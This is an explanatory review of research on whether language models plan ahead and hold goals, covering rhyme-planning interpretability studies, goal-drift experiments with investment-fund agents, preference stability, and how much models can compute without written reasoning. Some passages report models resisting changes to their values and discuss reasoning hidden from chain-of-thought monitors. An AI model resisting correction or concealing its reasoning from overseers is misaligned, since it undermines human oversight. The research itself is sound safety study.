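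The results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between *el* and *la* before a noun. Hanna and Ameisen found few features that represented the coming noun, and changing them made little difference. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, swapping the features that represented the coming noun produced the expected measure word about half the time in the largest model.

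### Planning a rhyme

An article comes immediately before its noun, so the planning horizon is two tokens. Rhyming couplets can test planning over a longer span, because the first line determines the sound at the end of the second. A poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits the line.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

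When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line usually ended in "habit". The words before it changed too, so the hunger became "a powerful habit" and was no longer compared to an animal. They could also add features for a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would write a line ending in that word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

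Haiku therefore met both conditions. The representation at the line break determined the last word and also shaped the words leading up to it. However, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models with 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another sound. The two largest models switched to the new sound in about 40% of cases. This is good evidence of forward planning, given that the models often failed to rhyme even without the intervention.

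To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to supply it again while they kept boosting the new sound. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more easily after the line written under the intervention than after the original line, but there was no clear difference. The models usually started the second line with little sign of a plan and retrieved the rhyme sound as the end approached.

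There were exceptions over short distances. In some couplets, the largest model had a feature for "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in children's stories, the model sometimes added a suitable phrase. In one story, a girl saw a cat "in the night", whereas without the boost she followed one. But only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent story that included the chosen word and changed its wording to fit it.

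### What happens at the line break

In Haiku, the features for the planned word were active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this also held for 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights.

They began with ordinary text, to find out how much a probe can predict without a rhyme. For the largest model in each family, they trained linear probes to predict the token the model would generate a given number of places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from overall word frequency. This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' findings, which covered only a few tokens ahead.

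In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted tokens eight positions ahead in ordinary text. In the largest models, the line-break probes also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. Their advantage over those probes grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In most of the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

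This could still be breadcrumbs, because at the line break the model may attend to the last word of the first line for some other reason and copy its sound without using the copy. To test this, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". During the "fright" run, they replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one from the "fear" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

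Replacing the state at the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. When the state was replaced after layer 33, the second line took the new rhyme in 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In every other model, replacing the state there had little or no effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the models.

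In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word was effective at changing the rhyme, but replacing the state at the line break was not. Around layer 30, this reversed. Ma and Rui call the change a handoff and traced it to attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the three heads with the strongest link had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of attempts.

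They then tested whether these five heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ran the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and recorded each head's output at the line break. Next, they inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

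The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui also counted only the final rhyme and did not test whether the earlier words changed to prepare for it. Their result for Gemma-3-27B therefore shows forward planning but does not establish whether the model also plans backward.

### Twenty-three models that seem to plan

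By contrast, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, based on tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

Their intervention, *steering*, adds a vector to the hidden state at a single token. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the line. To steer from one sound to another, they added

s = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

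Averaging over many lines removes most of what is specific to each line and leaves mainly the difference in sound. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. In most of them, steered lines had the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines had the correct one.

Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed earlier words in the line. After a first line about a bird's wing, Gemma2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions diverge after "above", several words before the rhyme.

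To measure this kind of preparation, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, the prompt "And stood for years, enduring every" doesn't show that the line should rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to choose "trick", the earlier words in the line must favour that ending. In all the models, the chosen word had the intended sound more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new sound about as strongly as normal lines favoured the original one.

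A shared topic may explain part of the normal result, since a line that ends in "light" may well lead to one about the night. It is a weaker explanation for the steered result, because the steering vector came from an average over lines on many subjects.

The researchers also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using questions that suggested one of two nouns, such as "elephant" or "whale". In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common.

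In a smaller test, Gemma3-27B had to say how many keys were left after four out of seven had gone missing. When steered towards the answer 1, it began with "is" in 93% of attempts and gave the answer 1 in 58%. When "is" was added to the prompt instead, it never answered 1, so the steering vector must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. Steering was unusually successful in this example. Across all the questions with the answer 3, it changed the answer to 1 only 9% of the time.

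### Planning and improvising in one small model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test and found less planning. They studied Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. They looked for features that promote a specific later token, then suppressed them at an earlier point. They counted a case as planning only if this changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the later one, and removed the later token from the output. They excluded tokens already in the prompt and cases where the intervention produced nonsense.

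Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion combined. The model improvised its rhyme, even though Haiku had planned one for almost the same prompt.

The results for code were mixed. Among 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear fit with either category in 36. One of the planned tasks was to sort pairs by their second element. In Python, this requires an extra instruction that refers to element "1", because counting starts at zero. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model printed the comma that introduces this instruction. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding a comma,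 and the program failed.

This feature was in the network's first layer, where little computation has taken place, so it may reflect a learned association between sorting and "1" more than a decision about how the code should end. It would count as a plan under the test either way, because the test measures only what a feature does, not how the model arrived at it.

Nainani and colleagues also examined the model before *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This earlier version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a correct and an incorrect continuation of a formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the incorrect one, the model produced the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability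 to plan. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the study used only 24 tasks, all of which the tuned model could already solve.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four tests of rhyming in open models.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Features for the rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | Larger models switch rhyme, but the rest of the line doesn't clearly prepare for it |
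| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion weights | The whole hidden state, at the line break or the last word | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | The average difference between two sounds, at the last word or the line break | All models switch rhyme, and earlier words favour the new one |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for one specific later word, at any earlier token | The model improvises the rhyme |

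Much of the apparent conflict between Ma and Rui's results and those of Maar and colleagues disappears when we compare interventions at the same position in the text. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, which had a strong effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B. Ma and Rui found the same effect in Gemma3-27B and did not test Gemma2-9B. In both studies, intervening at the last word of the first line worked in a wide range of models.

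The two papers differ over whether a successful intervention at the last word counts as evidence of planning. In the early layers, the hidden state at "fright" mostly records that the word is "fright", so replacing it with the state for "fear" is much like editing the prompt. A model that looked back for the rhyme sound only at the end of the second line would also respond to this change. Success at the last word is therefore weak evidence of forward planning by itself. Maar and colleagues' study provides better evidence because the words between the two line endings also changed and favoured the new rhyme.

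A plan doesn't have to be stored at the line break either, since later tokens can attend directly to the last word before it. When Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma3-27B from attending to the line break, it still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well. It did badly only when they blocked attention to both the line break and the last word. So the handoff that Ma and Rui discovered is one way this model carries the rhyme forward, but the model can rhyme without it.

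The tests for preparation also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept boosting the new sound while the model supplied the missing last word, so the model had a strong cue to the rhyme whichever line it was completing. With that cue present, a slight advantage in the wording could easily have gone unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, leaving the wording as the only cue. Their test can detect weaker preparation, but a result above chance doesn't mean the preparation was strong.

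Planning a sound also differs from planning a word. Nainani and colleagues required a feature for the exact word, such as "habit", so they would count a model that planned only a sound as improvising. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Gemma3-27B, less than when they steered towards whole rhyme families. Many of the open models probably plan a sound and choose the word later, whereas Haiku already represented particular words at the line break.

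In all three studies that compared models of different sizes, the larger ones also generally showed stronger signs of planning. But Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the open models, made no use of the line break, so training and architecture must affect planning as well as size.

### From one word to a longer plan

Haiku's "rabbit" features satisfy the definition of a goal representation on a very small scale. They specify an outcome, many different lines could lead to it, and changing the outcome makes the model take another route. This resembles swapping the goal room in the corridor puzzle. A network that outputs one token at a time can therefore use a later outcome to choose its present action.

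Finding a rhyme is much easier than finding a route. English has dozens of words that rhyme with "light", and a writer can lead up to most of them from almost any beginning. In a building where each branch has 16 corridors, only one first step is right, and nothing about the nearby rooms reveals which. The rhyming studies found a target and some adjustment of the words before it, but not an ordered series of intermediate targets or a comparison of several routes to the same target.

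The mechanisms also seem specific to each task. In Gemma2-9B, two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information, but Maar and colleagues found that the heads involved in rhyming contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common cases where planning reduces training error most. If so, a model's skill with rhymes is weak evidence of whether it can prepare a long argument or conceal an intention.

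These plans are also short-lived. In Gemma2-9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, before the model has written the rhyme, but inactive at the break after the second line. A goal that lasted through a whole conversation would have to work differently, or the model would have to keep recovering it from the text.

These studies do not rule out longer plans, because their methods mostly search for a representation of one particular word, and many goals have no such word. An agent trying to win a customer's trust might never write "trust". Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing which internal features caused it. They note that researchers have done little of this so far.

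The models in these experiments are also well behind the current frontier, and most of their training consisted of predicting existing text. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during this training, teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so failing to look ahead increases its loss very little. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from the "a" it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen expect this to put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test it.

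## Evidence that models hold goals over many steps

A planned rhyme guides a few words and then disappears, but a goal in the fuller sense lasts through many steps, guides many different actions, and leads to new ones when circumstances change. In behavioural tests, some language models have kept following a goal from their instructions for around 100,000 tokens. Researchers who examined the internal workings of such agents found information about the goal, but they have had little success redirecting the agents by changing it.

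### Where a language model can keep a goal

A lasting goal must be stored in a model's weights, in the text in its context window, or in outside memory that software can copy back into the window. The table's example is an agent that manages an investment fund.

| Where the goal is | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A trained tendency to help whoever is writing | Further training |
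| Prompt | "Maximise the fund's profits" | Editing the prompt |
| Text the model has written | A record of trades that all served profit | Clearing the conversation |
| Outside memory | A file listing the purchases still to make | Deleting the file |

The prompt and the agent's earlier trades can indicate different goals. If someone changes the goal in the prompt halfway through a task, the earlier trades still reflect the old goal, and a model that continues their pattern will keep pursuing it.

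Much of an agent's persistence can come from software around the model that tracks its progress. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until they had completed a given number of distinct, valid items. Agents often submitted the same item twice or stopped too early. When software kept track of what they had already found, agents succeeded in 69–78% of collection tasks and submitted no duplicates. In a second kind of task, software that tracked the remaining work raised success to 25–50% in settings where agents with simpler software never finished.

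### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One way to test for a goal is to ask how much it helps to predict what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Their measure compares two predictions of its next move. One assumes that the mouse moves at random. The other assumes that it favours actions with a higher value *U*:

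P_β(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, a′))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, the sum covers all possible actions *a*′, and β determines how strongly the mouse favours the better action. The goal-directedness score is the improvement over random guessing at the best value of β. For a single choice between *N* actions, it is

G = max_β E[log P_β(a | s)] − log(1/N)

Suppose *U* is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which predicts that percentage. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

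In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. A tennis player who is trying to win may behave just like one who is trying to win within a certain time, and a mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The score depends on which goal the researcher writes down. They also point out that when two mice compete, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and calculating it quickly becomes intractable.

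Behaviour in one setting fits many goals. Changing the setting, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food, can rule some of them out but will never leave exactly one. This makes it uncertain exactly which goal a system has, but doesn't show that it has none. The remaining candidates will usually predict the same behaviour in situations like those already tested. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) avoid choosing a single goal by asking whether a system's behaviour is nearly optimal for many simple rewards.

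### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

If random stacking gives a tower of 14 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, its score is 0.75. (These heights are invented.)

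The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10%. To find out what each model could do at its best, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task, such as estimating the height of one block, and combined the results in a simulation.

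Most models performed below their abilities. They all measured each block fewer times when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Encouraging the model in the prompt to "really go for it" improved results, but it still performed below its abilities.

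In another task, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high, so they could return to the task after an interruption. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

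A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to outcomes. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, and a model that gives up accuracy to use fewer tokens may be balancing two goals.

### Goals that drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long language model agents keep pursuing a goal set in the prompt. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, without directly ordering it to switch.

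The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

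Resisting pressure is fairly weak evidence of a goal, because an agent can do it by repeating its earlier trades. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end, notice when the fund had reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though it occasionally failed to sell stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the goal after a first phase of only 16 steps.

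To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the text the same length. The agents then drifted much less. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents therefore seem to have drifted mainly because they copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

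*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them resisted the pressure almost perfectly over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. Some of the others correctly identified the goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they already held.

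The researchers also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit had drifted from the new prompt, but one could equally say that they persisted in the goal expressed in their own earlier text.

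That ambiguity is a general problem for such tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent may also change its priorities for a good reason, such as new intelligence, and that testers have no standard criterion for distinguishing this from drift.

### What success at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals contains a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

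The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed probabilities of moving between states, and some way to get from every state to every other. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal as input. Given the same history and goal, it always acts the same way. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

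Let *p* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The observer can then estimate *p* with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *p* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.07. It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the agent pushes it, and then swings shut. The agent can turn left and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right and succeed if it opens more than *k* times. For *k* = 6, turning right succeeds with probability 0.65, and for *k* = 7, turning left succeeds with probability 0.62. The best agent therefore switches from right to left at *k* = 7, and an observer who sees this can estimate the door's probability as 7/10.

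Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly see and, if δ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random.

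The theorem gives reason to think that a model that can reach a wide range of long-term goals knows something about how its environment works. It doesn't show that any given language model can reach such goals. If a model always fails at one kind of goal, δ = 1 and the formula sets no limit on the error. Real tasks also include actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, so some states are not reachable from others. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

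An agent could meet every condition of the theorem without planning. The theorem concerns information in the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an agent that follows an enormous stored policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its world model. The theorem also does not show that an agent has goals of its own, because the observer supplies the goals.

### Looking for the goal inside an agent

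Arghal and colleagues looked for a representation of the goal in the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was not relying on a fixed rule such as always moving right.

A probe given the hidden states and the coordinates of a square identified what was on that square with about 70% accuracy. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in 15×15 mazes. After the model had written out its reasoning, the maze's layout was harder to decode from the hidden states, but accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however,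 because routes often continue in the same direction.

The researchers then compared the model's mistakes with the map they had decoded from its hidden states. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the maze. But its moves fitted the real maze slightly better (about 87%) than the decoded map (about 83%), so the probe probably did not recover exactly what the model used.

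Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's hidden states with those from a maze in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the last token before the move. Neither result isolates a goal representation, because replacing every layer at the maze tokens is almost the same as rewriting the maze in the prompt, and doing so at the last token is almost the same as replacing the decision itself.

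*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. A probe of an agent's last reasoning tokens predicted how settled the agent was on its next action (correlation 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length). But pushing the hidden states towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. The experiment covered only some layers, and nobody knows of a direction that works in this model, so the method may be the reason it failed.

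Interventions can work when researchers know what to look for. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights to write out the state of a simple system after each operation. The researchers then changed the internal representation of one written state but not the visible text. The model applied the next operation to the changed state. When the researchers also changed the operation, the answer changed correctly, so the edit was not simply favouring one particular answer.

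The same design would work for swapping the goal room in the corridor puzzle, but nobody seems to have reported such a result for a language-model agent.

### Preferences that change with the context

Goals in the weights are harder to test because nobody has written them down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of preferences were circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A *utility function*, which gives each outcome a single value, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

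*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences survive a change of task. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, without any context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. However, an average of 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the relative value of two outcomes typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

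Some of these changes concern safety. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

Rewording had less effect than context. In a separate test in which Llama-3.3-70B compared countries, context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, whereas paraphrasing did so in 10%. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports a similar contrast across six model families. Describing a situation in value-laden terms reversed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the description more vivid had no additional effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than any single one.

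lydianottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, draws a more radical conclusion from a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models. The post borrows a distinction from Daniel Paleka between strong preferences, which survive reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials. Because models seem to have mostly weak preferences and their output is partly random, Nottingham prefers to describe them as Markov chains.

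The evidence supports the criticism of a single, precise utility function. But the proposed alternative, describing the model as a Markov chain, doesn't rule out goals, because every language model with a finite window is a Markov chain, whether or not it pursues anything. Randomness doesn't rule out goals either, since the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time still has a positive score. A reader of the post objected that the real reason models don't maximise a reward is that they are trained on scattered fragments of human behaviour.

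A model can also have unstable preferences and a stable goal. For example, it can give inconsistent answers about the value of a life and still pursue the profit goal in its prompt for 30 steps. A model writing for Reddit may choose whatever suits the post, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

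### Goals of the model's own

Philosophers who tie agency to living bodies have a different objection, that a language model is not an autonomous agent, however well it performs. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it, and its goals arise from its own activity. A language model neither produces nor maintains itself, and its norms come from its developers and users.

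The experiments don't contradict this, since researchers supplied the goals in all the tests of drift and effort. But a model can act on a goal that nobody in the conversation gave it. Arike and colleagues found that messages pulled agents off course most effectively when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models. They also cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt told them to.

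Those values still came from training, so the models did not generate them in the philosophers' sense. For safety, it matters more whether such a goal survives attempts to redirect it. The drift experiments tested only goals given in prompts, so they did not measure this.

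## What models can do with and without written reasoning

When GPT-5.5 must answer immediately, without written reasoning, it can handle questions that take a person about three minutes. Agents that reason in text and use tools now complete 41% of a set of freelance projects, half of which took a professional more than eleven hours. Some safety researchers find this gap reassuring because it suggests a model can't carry out a long, complicated plan without writing much of it down where people can read it.

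### Answering at once

"When was Obama's wife born?" is a *two-hop* question because a model has to recall who Obama's wife is and then when she was born. If the model can write out its reasoning, it can write "Michelle Obama" and look up the date in a later forward pass. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both look-ups in one pass, and the second works only if the layers that store the date come after the layers that work out the name.

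A comment on the LessWrong post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* reports that models do badly on such questions unless they write out the middle step. The commenter thinks models do better when they can do the look-ups in advance. If a model is asked which country the second city in a list belongs to, it can look up each city's country as it reads the list, and then only has to pick one. If it is asked to put the world's capitals in order and name the 23rd without writing the order out, it has nothing to look up in advance.

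Newer models are better at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way. GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-hop questions.

A similar change has occurred in mathematics. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when it had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, so newer models seem to have learned during training to use the extra parallel computation that filler allows.

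The broadest measurements come from Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With their co-authors, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before an answer. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate, which one can write as

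p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to answer the question, β determines how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the question length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a three-minute horizon and β = 1 would correctly answer 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute ones.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691). An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for agents that were allowed to reason in text. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues think this is because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

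They also measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, needed to solve it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can solve questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens. A forward pass has far too few layers to replace 1,500 passes that each depend on the last, so much of o3-mini's written reasoning was probably not serial work.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, and some questions test factual recall more than reasoning. Better prompts might also raise the scores, because answering without written reasoning is unusual for a model trained to reason.

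The three-minute figure for mathematics is probably already out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of newer models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had got beyond six minutes. The tasks differ from those of Ward and colleagues, so the 40-minute and three-minute figures don't belong on one trend line. But the increase within AISI's own tests is nearly sevenfold, which would have taken two to three years at the rates Ward and colleagues found for individual subjects.

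### Planning benchmarks

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with a program that checks the answers. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names of the actions and objects.

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. This gap was Kambhampati's main evidence that such models retrieve plans instead of making them. Telling a model to write out its steps didn't help much. Kambhampati's group found that examples of step-by-step reasoning helped only when they closely matched the problem, and helped less as the stacks of blocks grew.

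Results improved in 2024 with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves.

A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave GPT-5 harder problems from an international planning competition. With the original names, it solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the names still lowered its score, though by less than it had for earlier models. Familiar wording evidently still helps, but a model that only retrieved plans should have done far worse.

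This history is good evidence that written reasoning matters, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The reasoning models were also trained differently, and GPT-4 could also write out its steps but gained little from it. The proofs about chain of thought show what a model could do by writing out steps, which the models of 2023 mostly hadn't learned to do.

### Long projects, tools and outside memory

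In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents produce work at least as good as a professional's on real freelance projects, such as design and data work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

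An agent can finish such a project without planning it all in advance, by doing one part, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. The index therefore measures persistence and correction at least as much as foresight. It also measures the model, tools and files together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

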